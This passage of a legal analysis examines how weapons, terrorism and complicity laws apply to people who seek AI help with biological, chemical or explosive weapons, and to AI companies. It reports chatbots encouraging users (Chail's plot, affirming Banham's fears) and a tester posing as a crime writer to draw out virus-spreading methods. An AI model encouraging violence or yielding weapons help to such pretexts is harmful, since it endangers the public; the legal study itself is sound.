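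Section 2332a applies to a person working alone only if they have used, or attempted or threatened to use, a weapon of mass destruction. Merely developing or possessing one is not enough. But the section defines such weapons broadly enough to include ordinary bombs, as well as biological, chemical and radiological weapons. For several years it excluded chemical weapons, which had their own offence, until Congress removed that exception in 2004.

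Britain's original ban covered acquiring and keeping an agent but did not list transferring it. An amendment to section 1 of the Act, *Restriction on development etc. of certain biological agents and toxins*, now forbids transferring an agent that is likely to be kept or used for a non-peaceful purpose. It also covers people who arrange such a transfer between others, so it could apply to a broker who never handles the agent.

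Argentina, a civil-law country, has relied on its general criminal code. In a 2011 United Nations compilation, it told other BWC members that Article 189 bis of the code dealt with its duties under Articles I and IV of the convention. Article 189 bis sets a prison term of five to fifteen years for making, acquiring, supplying or possessing toxic or biologically dangerous materials in order to contribute to crimes against public safety. It does not mention developing a weapon, so it covers weapon designs poorly. However, it does punish giving instructions for preparing the materials, so it could cover a human adviser who would be hard to describe as a weapon-maker.

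Botswana, whose law combines Roman-Dutch and English traditions, chose a dedicated statute. Botswana Laws' *Biological and Toxin Weapons (Prohibition)* (2018) bans the use of biological weapons, regulates controlled agents and toxins, and extends to acts abroad. It binds the state and rules out the defence that a person acted officially or under a superior's orders. A government scientist who used an AI system for weapons work could not use a minister's instructions as a defence.

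These laws do not need to mention AI to cover someone who uses it to make a physical weapon. They are much less certain to cover someone who has only a digital design, whether it was produced with AI or older software.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

A treaty can require a country to create a crime that its national legislature would otherwise have no power to create. This problem is greatest in federal countries such as the United States, where the states prosecute most murders and assaults, and Congress can legislate only under powers the Constitution gives it.

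The Supreme Court read those powers broadly in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, in which both sides promised to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri argued that regulating the birds was up to the state. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass a statute necessary and proper for implementing it.

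*Bond v. United States* (2014) tested the reach of section 229, the chemical weapons offence. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant. On at least 24 occasions, she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox or doorknob. The friend usually noticed them and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229, and she received a six-year sentence.

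The statute's wording seemed to cover the conduct, because the U.S. Code's *Definitions* repeat the CWC's general-purpose criterion, a broad test of purpose, type and quantity. Prosecutors had therefore treated a domestic dispute as a chemical weapons case, and Verrilli, Carlin and colleagues relied on this wording to defend the prosecution in *Brief for the United States*.

All nine justices agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand. Six, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, held that courts should not read a federal statute as taking over local crimes that the states normally prosecute unless Congress clearly says so. They found that section 229 did not clearly say this, and noted that nobody would ordinarily describe Bond's conduct as chemical warfare. The other three thought the statute did cover her but was unconstitutional in her case. Because the majority decided the case on the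 statute's meaning, it left *Missouri v. Holland* in place.

The majority said the ruling would not disrupt federal prosecutions for assassination, terrorism or acts that could cause mass suffering. A man who asked a chatbot how to poison his wife would probably face a state charge such as attempted murder, while one who prepared a toxic chemical to kill a crowd could still be charged under section 229. Cases between these two are uncertain, and using AI would not in itself make a local crime federal.

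Section 2332a has a clearer constitutional basis because, for attacks on people inside the United States, it requires a connection to interstate or foreign commerce, such as the use of a commercial facility to further the crime. Planning an attack with an online chatbot would probably meet this requirement. Planning it with an open-weight model on one's own computer might not, but the purchase of materials or the attack's economic effects could still provide the connection.

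Other countries can avoid Bond's problem by reserving the gravest weapons offence for people who intend, or knowingly risk, large-scale harm. These countries would then need to ensure that ordinary criminal law covered smaller attacks, because the CWC sets no minimum number of victims.

### Whether AI needs its own offence

Some legislators have started to treat the use of AI as relevant to the crime itself. In April 2025 Peru made it an aggravating circumstance, which increases the sentence, for several crimes including child pornography, defamation and fraud. *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto, 2025), written for the EU-funded justice and security programme EL PACCTO 2.0, proposes a broader version for Latin America and the Caribbean.

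Article 5 of the model law would raise the maximum penalty when someone uses AI for terrorism, to cause or attempt to cause a death, or to commit "any other serious offenses". That final category would cover most crimes involving biological or chemical weapons. Article 8 would create a separate crime of designing or supplying an AI system for the purpose of committing an offence against a victim.

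The best argument for an AI offence is fair notice. A person reading a statute from 1974 might not realise that work on his laptop could count as developing a biological weapon. An explicit law would make this clear, and it would give the police a clearer reason to intervene before he obtained any material. Peralta and colleagues add that a common model helps with extradition, since many countries will extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both countries.

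A heavier sentence for using AI is harder to justify. The British and American biological weapons offences already carry life imprisonment, so an aggravating circumstance could not raise the maximum. Someone willing to risk life in prison is also unlikely to be deterred because using a chatbot might make the sentence worse. And someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a poison is no more blameworthy than someone who learns it from a textbook. AI might justify a longer sentence where it made the attack larger, but judges can already consider an attack's scale.

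Any special offence also needs a definition of AI and proof that the defendant used it. The model law borrows its definition of an AI system from European instruments, but its description of "use" is awkward. It refers to evading the authorities, amplifying attacks or exploiting more victims, "all while minimizing the risk of detection". Read strictly, this might exclude someone who asked a public chatbot for help under his own name, since he made detection more likely. Defence lawyers would have good reason to contest this wording, even when the defendant clearly possessed the poison.

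The case for making it a crime to supply an AI system is stronger, because existing weapons laws may not cover someone who builds a model specifically to design pathogens for terrorists but has not yet supplied it. A national law could cover that person without being specific to AI. It could borrow the test for software in the maritime and aviation treaties and apply it to anyone who makes or supplies such software, even if they never carry it on a ship or aircraft.

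A technology-neutral law is therefore the better choice for most countries. It could forbid developing a biological or chemical weapon "by any means, including computer-based design", and separately forbid making or supplying software for that purpose. This wording would give people much of the notice that supporters of an AI-specific offence want, and it would still apply if weapon-makers moved to tools that nobody called AI. The law would not normally cover the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, who has no hostile purpose even if a customer does.

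## When a person who seeks AI help commits a crime

The main weapons offences apply to people who develop, make, acquire or keep a weapon. Someone who asks a chatbot for help may be months away from doing any of these things, so the police may need an offence that applies earlier. Britain has several, and some cover a person who has only read or kept dangerous instructions. American federal law generally applies only once the person acts on them.

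Suppose a man wants to poison strangers. He asks a chatbot how toxins affect the body, then asks it to help him make one for an attack. He saves the answer, buys supplies and starts work in his garage.

### Asking the chatbot

Asking the general question is legal in the United States, where the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to receive information in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). It is normally legal in Britain too, but section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to engage in "any conduct" in preparation for terrorism with the intention of committing a terrorist act or helping someone else to commit one. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and prosecutors need not identify a particular target. In theory, even a harmless-looking question could be part of this offence, but prosecutors would have to prove the intention from other evidence.

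The Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Muhammad Billal sentencing remarks* (2026) show how that evidence can build up. The judge described messages in which Billal praised terrorists as fighters for justice, a search about the rewards of martyrdom, and later searches about how the police find people. A student of religion might also search for the rewards of martyrdom, but alongside the messages, the search helps to show what Billal wanted.

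Section 5 covers only terrorism, which must aim to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. It does not apply if the man in the example wants private revenge. In 2025 Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, recommended a new offence of preparing to kill two or more people, whatever the motive.

The request for help with a weapon is more serious, but American law does not make it a crime in itself. Section 175, the federal biological weapons offence, covers attempts, but prosecutors must prove that the man intended to commit the crime and took a "substantial step" towards it, meaning conduct that strongly confirms his intention. One request for instructions will usually not be enough, because he may only be considering the idea. If he spent weeks using a design tool to refine a toxin for the attack, prosecutors would have a much stronger case.

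English law defines attempt more narrowly. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, the act must be "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man had entered a school, and his discarded rucksack contained a knife, rope and tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had prepared for the crime but had not yet tried to commit it. By that standard, someone who has only asked for instructions has not attempted to make a weapon.

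Section 54 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to receive instruction in making or using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The section does not specify a human instructor, so receiving a chatbot's answer might be enough. But a court could also interpret the ambiguity in the defendant's favour and decide that "instruction" has to come from a person. The defendant has a defence if his purpose had nothing to do with terrorism, so someone planning a private revenge could avoid conviction under this section by explaining his motive.

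### Keeping the answer

Section 58 of the same Act is the main British offence for dangerous information. It makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist and, since 2019, to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, held in *R v G* (2009) that the information must by its nature call for an explanation and that the defendant must know what kind of information he has. Instructions for making a weapon would probably qualify, unlike a chemistry textbook.

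The section refers to a "document or record", and a chatbot's answer does not exist until the user asks for it. A user who saves the answer has clearly made a record. If he only reads it on screen, prosecutors would have to argue that the conversation is already an electronic record, which seems likely but is less certain. If the chatbot refuses, they might charge him with attempting to collect the information, because asking was all he needed to do to get it.

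The quality of the answer also matters, since complete nonsense would not be useful to a terrorist. An answer with some errors could still be useful enough. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Dihan Rahman sentencing remarks* (2026), expert evidence established that someone could follow one of Rahman's videos and produce a working incendiary device. In a chatbot case, the prosecution would probably need an expert to assess the answer in the same way.

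Keeping such material can lead to prison. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Luton man jailed for terrorism offences after banned documents found* reports a sentence of two and a half years for Abdullah bin Yassir, 23, who had explosives instructions and other extremist content on his devices. Courts can be more lenient with children. Langford's *Teen sentenced over bomb-making video and weapons* (2026) reports that a 14-year-old from Nottinghamshire received a three-year youth rehabilitation order after admitting that he had a bomb-making video and an offensive weapon and had committed racially aggravated criminal damage.

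The United States has no general offence like section 58. Keeping a saved AI answer is not normally a crime there, though the answer can be evidence of a later crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Vienna man pleads guilty to illegally possessing ricin* describes how Russell Vane searched for instructions on his federal workplace computer in December 2022, then extracted the toxin at home. The searches helped to explain what he had done, but the crime he pleaded guilty to was possessing ricin without the required registration.

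### Buying supplies and starting work

Whether the man completes the crime by buying supplies can depend on the type of weapon. Both countries' chemical weapons laws follow the CWC in covering a toxic chemical's ingredients, so buying an ingredient for an attack can be the complete offence. The biological weapons laws cover agents and toxins but not ordinary raw materials, so someone who buys materials to make a toxin has at most attempted the crime.

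American prosecutors can bring an attempt charge quite early. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Indicted For Attempting to Acquire Deadly Toxin, Ricin* concerns Cheng Le, who was arrested in December 2014. A jury later convicted him, and he received 16 years in prison. Le was trying to obtain the finished toxin, which is a clearer attempt than buying raw materials. In England, buying raw materials might be "merely preparatory" to making a toxin, in which case prosecutors would need section 5 or another offence.

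Controls on supplies can fill part of this gap. Britain's Poisons Act 1972 requires members of the public to have a licence for certain poisons and explosives ingredients, so prosecutors can often prove a case without showing a plan for an attack. Harry Whittaker pleaded guilty to offences under that Act, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. A jury also convicted him of four offences of making or possessing explosive substances (Mayo, 2026, *R v Harry Whittaker sentencing remarks*).

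The Metropolitan Police reported that Whittaker claimed he was merely curious about science. Curiosity can be a defence to the explosives offence he faced, because the offence does not apply to someone with a "lawful object". In *R v Copeland* (2020), the Supreme Court accepted that private experiments and self-education could count as lawful objects, but the jury still convicted Whittaker.

Prosecutors can also charge several stages separately. Hello Rayo's *Essex neo-nazi stung by MI5 operation when trying to buy a gun* describes the trial of a man named Coleman, who admitted possessing ten documents useful to terrorists and attempting to possess a gun and ammunition. He denied preparing a terrorist attack but was convicted of that too. Similar charges would suit someone who had saved a chatbot's instructions and then ordered materials.

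Leaving the order to an AI agent should not help him avoid liability. American law treats a person who deliberately causes someone or something else to do a criminal act as if he had done it himself, and English law has a similar rule for people who act through an innocent agent. The American Model Penal Code, which federal courts often consult, lists soliciting an innocent agent among the acts that can be a substantial step. The drafters had human agents in mind, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a machine.

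The case is much simpler once the man starts making the toxin. He has probably begun to "develop" or "produce" a biological weapon, and he has at least attempted to. He can be convicted of the attempt even though the chatbot gave him a method that could never work, because both American federal law and the 1981 Act allow a conviction for attempting something that was in fact impossible if the defendant intended to commit the crime.

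### When the only partner is a machine

Conspiracy law normally lets the police act before anyone buys materials. Two people who agree to make a biological weapon commit a crime under both English and American law, although the general American conspiracy statute also requires one of them to act on the plan. An agreement between a person and a chatbot does not count, because a chatbot is not a person. English law requires an agreement with "any other person", and American federal courts have long held that even a human government informer cannot be a defendant's only co-conspirator, because the informer does not really agree.

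A solicitation charge fails for the same reason. The federal offence covers trying to persuade "another person" to commit a violent felony. England's Serious Crime Act 2007 forbids encouraging or assisting an offence, but a machine cannot commit one. If the man shares the chatbot's plan with a friend who agrees to help, the ordinary rules apply.

The Star's *A man was encouraged by a chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (2023) describes how Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow after a chatbot "girlfriend" had encouraged him. He pleaded guilty to offences including one under the Treason Act 1842 and was sentenced to nine years. Prosecutors did not need to prove a conspiracy because Chail had gone to the castle with a weapon. If he had stayed at home, his conversations with the chatbot would have been much harder to prosecute.

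Whether this is a real gap depends on why the law punishes conspiracy. One reason is that people in a group reinforce each other's commitment and find it harder to back out. A chatbot can encourage a user, but he can close the program without angering an accomplice. Another is that a group can divide the work and do more than one person could. AI agents increasingly resemble human partners in this respect. A broader preparation offence would deal with this better than a legal fiction that the machine had agreed to the crime.

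### Giving instructions to others

In the United States, a person who gives weapon-making instructions faces a greater risk of criminal liability than a person who asks for them. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction if the person doing so either intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence or knows that a particular recipient intends to do so. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

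Section 842(p) does not yet cover the man in the example, because he has asked for information rather than taught it. It could apply if he posted the chatbot's answer in a forum and urged readers to use it for an attack. In 2020 Jarrett Smith, an American soldier who had shared explosives instructions online, was sentenced to 30 months in prison after pleading guilty under the section. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 has a similar offence of distributing terrorist publications, which also covers people who act recklessly.

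The section requires this guilty state of mind partly because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that the government may not punish someone for advocating violence unless the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Telling a chatbot that poisoning people would be justified is therefore very unlikely to be a crime in itself.

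Detailed instructions can receive less First Amendment protection than opinions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three people murdered by a reader of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, sued its publisher. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar their claim that the publisher had aided the murders. But this was a civil case, and the publisher had conceded for the purposes of argument that it intended to help criminals. The decision supports laws like section 842(p) against people who knowingly help a killer, but offers only weak support for punishing a reader or someone who publishes technical information for ordinary purposes.

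The First Amendment does not prevent prosecutors from using a defendant's words to prove his intent. If he tells a chatbot that he wants to poison a crowd and then orders the ingredients, prosecutors can show the jury the conversation. The constitutional difficulty arises when the request to the chatbot is the only conduct charged.

### Scientists and safety testers

British law protects freedom of expression less strongly, and researchers there rely mainly on the defence of "reasonable excuse" in section 58. Since 2019 the Act has expressly listed journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses. Other excuses can also qualify, so someone testing models for an AI company could use the defence too. If the defendant produces some evidence of the excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

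In 2017 a jury acquitted Josh Walker, a student who had printed part of a bomb-making manual for a university role-playing game. But in *R v G*, where a prisoner with schizophrenia had collected explosives information to annoy the prison staff, the House of Lords held that this motive could not be a reasonable excuse.

Safety testers can look much like attackers. In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (2026), Alexe describes posing as a crime writer and asking a chatbot about ways to spread a virus. She published screenshots with the sensitive parts removed and said the exercise was only for research. A tester in Britain would be wise to record the work's purpose beforehand, get approval from an employer or university, and keep the answers secure.

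American testers face less legal risk from asking questions, because they would not normally have the intention or knowledge that section 842(p) requires. They face more if they check an answer in a laboratory because, as Vane's case shows, possessing certain toxins without registration is a crime even if the prosecution does not prove a plan to hurt anyone.

### Prosecutions involving AI

Most known prosecutions involving chatbots concern explosives. Ben Banham, a supermarket manager from Essex, called ChatGPT "Prometheus" and discussed his fears of war and social collapse with it. *Man charged after explosives found at property in Pitsea* (McGachy, 2026) reports that officers found a homemade device in his flat in March 2026 and that prosecutors charged him with making an explosive with intent to endanger life or damage property. Talker News was still covering the case in November, in *Is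 ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026).

By the time of his trial in September, Banham was charged with possessing explosives with intent, according to Talker News. He pleaded guilty to possessing the device but denied intending to hurt anyone or cause damage. The prosecution showed jurors his ChatGPT messages and argued that he had accepted the chatbot's encouragement while ignoring warnings from people close to him. In one exchange, the chatbot told him he was not paranoid.

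The messages could support either side. They show that Banham was preoccupied with danger, but much of the conversation was about protecting his family. His diary was probably more damaging, because it described a plan for a device that could injure or kill as "a last resort". The judge warned jurors not to believe what ChatGPT had said about British law, so its assurances were relevant to Banham's state of mind but not to what the law allowed.

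A New York grand jury indicted Michael Gann in July 2025. NBC News' *Helped by AI, man built bombs he planned to detonate in Manhattan* (2025) reports that he allegedly built seven bombs with AI's help. In India, the National Investigation Agency's charge sheet on the Red Fort car bombing in Delhi accuses Jasir Bilal Wani of using ChatGPT to research rocket-based explosive devices, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026). These are accusations, and neither report establishes how much the AI contributed.

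In another Indian case, described by Alexe, a doctor and two younger men allegedly tried to make ricin for the Islamic State's Khorasan branch. The Gujarat police uncovered the plot in November 2025. The doctor reportedly used search engines and at least one chatbot to look for ingredients and suppliers. Investigators concluded that he had not isolated the toxin. On these facts, prosecutors in Britain or America could charge conspiracy as well as attempt, because he had human partners.

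AI can also help with parts of a plan other than the weapon. A British jury heard that Mohamed Mohamoud used an AI bot when trying to contact a terrorist group in Somalia, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Man went to Somalia ‘in attempt to join Isis’*. He denied preparing acts of terrorism. Some users never face a court. Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, shot himself just before the explosion. Police told Fortune (2025) that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

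### Toxin and chemical cases without known AI use

The reports of the main toxin and chemical prosecutions do not mention AI, but they show which charges prosecutors would probably use. In October 2026 a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted Brandon Baxter on two charges involving ricin: "Prohibitions with Respect to Biological Weapons" and possession of a toxin by a restricted person (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*).

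The first charge has the same name as section 175, which contains both an offence punishable by life imprisonment and the lesser offence of unjustified possession. Salley (2026) reports in *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges* that Baxter faces up to 15 years on both counts together. This suggests that the prosecutors chose the lesser offence, which would not require them to prove that he planned an attack.

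The other charge probably relies on Baxter's conviction over the 2012 bridge plot, since federal law bars people with serious convictions from possessing certain listed toxins. Prosecutors would have to prove little more than that he had the toxin and such a conviction. Neither charge would depend on how he learned to obtain or make ricin. If investigators had found chatbot records, prosecutors could have used them to show knowledge or purpose without adding a charge.

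Prosecutors with better evidence of purpose can also charge the more serious offence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Akron Man Sentenced to Six Years in Prison for Possessing Ricin* reports that a jury convicted Jeff Levenderis of possessing ricin for use as a weapon, possessing ricin, and two counts of lying to the FBI. In Michigan, a suspect in a ricin exposure incident faces up to 20 years in prison, according to WOOD Radio's *Suspect in Hastings ricin exposure incident arraigned* (2026).

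In the most serious recent British case, Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in Southport in 2024. He also pleaded guilty to producing ricin, under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, and to possessing a terrorist training manual, under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000. The police had not identified a terrorist cause, which would have made it difficult to charge him with preparing terrorist acts under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006. He received a life sentence with a minimum of 52 years.

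Jordan Richardson had an ideological motive. He had notes containing plans for an attack and instructions for making mustard gas, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, and a jury convicted him of six terrorism charges. The Campaign Against Antisemitism (2025) reported that the preparation offence included acquiring weapons, researching explosives and considering possible locations. Richardson claimed that his online messages were fantasy role-play. Sky News' *Jordan Richardson* (2026) reports that the judge, like the jury, rejected this because of the nature, persistence and frequency of his posts. She sentenced him to life with a minimum of 16 years. A chatbot user could easily offer the same excuse, and it would be more convincing if the user had never bought a weapon.

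### Whether the request itself should be a crime

The main argument for criminalising a request for weapons help is that the police could intervene sooner. Alexe points out that investigators have traditionally looked for physical signs, such as suspicious purchases and laboratory activity, while chatbots let people do more of the early work in private conversations. By the time a suspect orders materials, he may already have a workable plan. In the United States, someone who plans alone with a chatbot also avoids the conspiracy charge he would face for making the same plan with a friend.

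Most people who ask alarming questions will never attack anyone. There have been only a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, all fairly small, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article on Esvelt's tests. If 100,000 people a year asked a chatbot something that sounded like a request for a weapon, and ten of them meant it, an offence based only on the words would also criminalise the other 99,990, including novelists, worried parents and teenagers showing off.

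Requiring proof of a hostile purpose would protect most innocent users, but a conversation is often poor proof. Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom prosecutors accused of starting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, had asked ChatGPT for pictures of a burning city months before the fire. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that he swore at the chatbot when it objected that the scene was too violent. The requests look sinister after a fire, but many people ask for violent pictures. The first jury split 10–2, and a second convicted him in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026). Prosecutors had an actual fire to connect him to, but if the request itself were the crime, a court would have no evidence outside the conversation to test his purpose against.

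Making it an offence to ask an AI for help with these weapons might also push dangerous users towards open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can see the conversation. Researchers and curious students would be the most likely to stop asking, because they have more to lose from an arrest than dangerous users do. In the United States, such a law would probably also face a serious First Amendment challenge.

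The better option is an offence of preparing a mass-casualty attack, which would require proof that the person intended the attack and did something to bring it about. It should apply whatever the motive, as Hall recommended. Lengthy work on a weapon design with an AI model could be enough if other evidence, such as messages or a diary, showed what the design was for, but a single question to a chatbot should not be. Some dangerous people would remain free for longer under this rule, but the police could still investigate them and wait for the first purchase. Waiting is riskier if AI makes the later steps easier. According to an Indian defence institute that Alexe cites, more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s caused no mass casualties, generally because the makers produced only impure toxin.

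## Criminal liability of AI companies for what their systems help to do

When someone prepares an attack with a chatbot's help, prosecutors may want to charge the company that runs the chatbot as well as the user. Resolution 1540 obliges states to prohibit companies from assisting weapon-makers, and most countries rely on their ordinary law of complicity to do this. No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI company over a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The closest example so far is a criminal investigation in Florida over a shooting.

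### What a helper must know and intend

An accomplice is guilty only if someone else commits or attempts the crime. American federal law also requires the helper to intend that the crime succeed. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a man had joined a drug deal that ended in gunfire. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could convict him of helping with the gun crime only if they proved he knew about the gun early enough to walk away.

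English law is similar. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that a helper must intend to assist or encourage the crime. Foreseeing that someone might commit it is evidence of that intention but does not replace it. But the helper need not know every detail. In 1978 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had guided terrorists to a pub in Northern Ireland without knowing which kind of attack they planned. By that reasoning, a manager who deliberately helped a customer make a weapon could be guilty without knowing which toxin the customer had chosen.

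The Serious Crime Act 2007 goes further in England by making it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that someone will commit the crime and that the act will assist it. Prosecutors need not show that the helper wanted the crime to happen, or that it did happen.

These rules fit AI providers badly because a company may be sure that a few of its millions of users are dangerous, even if it doesn't know about any particular crime.

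Timing is also a problem, because criminal law normally requires the act and the guilty state of mind to exist together, and a company trains and releases its model long before most users form any plan. This is less of an obstacle for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, because the company keeps providing the service and can close an account once it learns what the user is doing. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot cut off someone who already has a copy.

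### How a company acquires a state of mind

A company has no mind, so the law treats the thoughts of certain people as the company's own. American federal courts use the broadest rule. Since 1909 they have held companies responsible for crimes that employees, even junior ones, commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. But for most serious crimes, the Model Penal Code, which has influenced many state laws, requires the board or a senior manager to have authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence.

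English courts traditionally looked only at the few people who directed a company when deciding whether it was criminally liable. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords decided that the manager of one supermarket was not among them. Parliament widened the rule in 2023, making companies liable for economic crimes that senior managers commit while acting within their authority. The bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 contained a government clause extending this liability to other crimes.

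Knowledge may also be scattered among staff. A reviewer might see a strange conversation without understanding it, while a biologist who could recognise the danger never sees the text and the billing team knows who the customer is. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew about cash withdrawals that the bank had failed to report. Other American courts have been reluctant to use this "collective knowledge" to establish a guilty intention that no individual had. Collective knowledge might therefore help to prove that an AI company knew the facts, but it would not prove that the company meant to assist an attack.

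Under Australia's federal criminal code, prosecutors can also rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. This would suit a case against a company whose managers routinely punished staff for raising safety concerns.

It is less clear whether a company "knows" what its software has detected. If an automatic filter marks a conversation as dangerous and no employee reads it, a court would probably find that the company had no actual knowledge. But American law treats wilful blindness as knowledge when a person believes a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A company that turned off its alerts because it expected them to reveal weapon-makers could fall under that rule, whereas one that merely had too few reviewers probably would not.

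### General services and products that criminals use

Two recent Supreme Court decisions show how American judges are likely to treat a service that both criminals and the general public use. Both were civil cases, but the Court relied on principles from criminal complicity.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism statute, arguing that the companies knew the group used their platforms and had failed to remove it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that complicity requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing, and that the companies had treated the group like any other user. Their recommendation software matched content to viewers without regard to what the content was. The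 relatives also had not alleged that the attackers used the platforms to plan this attack.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of helping rogue dealers supply drug cartels. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. It found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and that the makers' failure to supervise dealers more strictly showed at most indifference. The fact that they designed guns that appealed to cartel members was weak evidence against them, because law-abiding customers bought the same guns.

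An AI company could use both decisions in its defense. It sells a general service, most of its customers are honest, and weak safeguards resemble the gun makers' weak supervision. But a chatbot composes answers for the individual user, rather than just displaying what other people have written, and may correct the user's mistakes over several weeks. This difference could matter because the Court in *Taamneh* accepted that very substantial help can make up for weaker evidence of the helper's state of mind.

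The Court also left open the possibility that sellers of unusually dangerous goods could be liable, citing *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). In that case, a drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have needed, after federal officials had warned it that convicted doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld the company's conspiracy conviction. An AI company that kept giving a customer detailed weapons help after a similar warning would be much more like the drug company than like Twitter.

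### The Florida investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder and intend to seek the death penalty. Ikner had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to chat logs described in WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). State officials say he also sought information about guns and ammunition.

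Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) bases the investigation on Florida law, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder".

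Comparing ChatGPT to a person leaves out the hardest part of the case, which is that prosecutors need to find the guilty state of mind among OpenAI's staff. Florida's standard jury instruction on complicity requires a conscious intent that the criminal act be done. The state has not publicly identified any employee who read Ikner's messages before the shooting or who wanted him to succeed.

The subpoena demanded more than two years of policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. It also demanded lists of ChatGPT employees and charts of OpenAI's senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. The charts could help prosecutors establish who was responsible for a decision and whether that person's knowledge counts as the company's.

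Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, compare this with a civil case in New Mexico, where a jury found Meta liable after seeing evidence that the company had been repeatedly warned about harm to children and kept the design choices that contributed to it. They think Florida may be looking for similar evidence, and that the case could depend on whether OpenAI consciously disregarded a known danger. Such evidence would strongly support a finding of recklessness, but complicity in murder requires intent, so prosecutors might have to consider manslaughter instead. They would then have to prove that the company's conduct caused the deaths, despite the gunman's own decision to shoot.

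OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", and that the company had voluntarily shared information with the police (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The public availability of the information does not rule out complicity, because the help need not be indispensable. A lookout is guilty even if the burglars would have managed without him. Public availability is more relevant to intent, because answering an ordinary factual question does not show a wish to help a murderer.

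Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act may also block some state prosecutions of AI companies. It protects online services from many state-law claims and prosecutions over content that other people create. It probably gives less protection for a chatbot's answers, because the company's own system composes them, but the courts have not settled the question.

Florida and private plaintiffs are also pursuing civil claims. On 1 June the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Attorney General Uthmeier then asked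 for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare these suits to earlier claims against Meta in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

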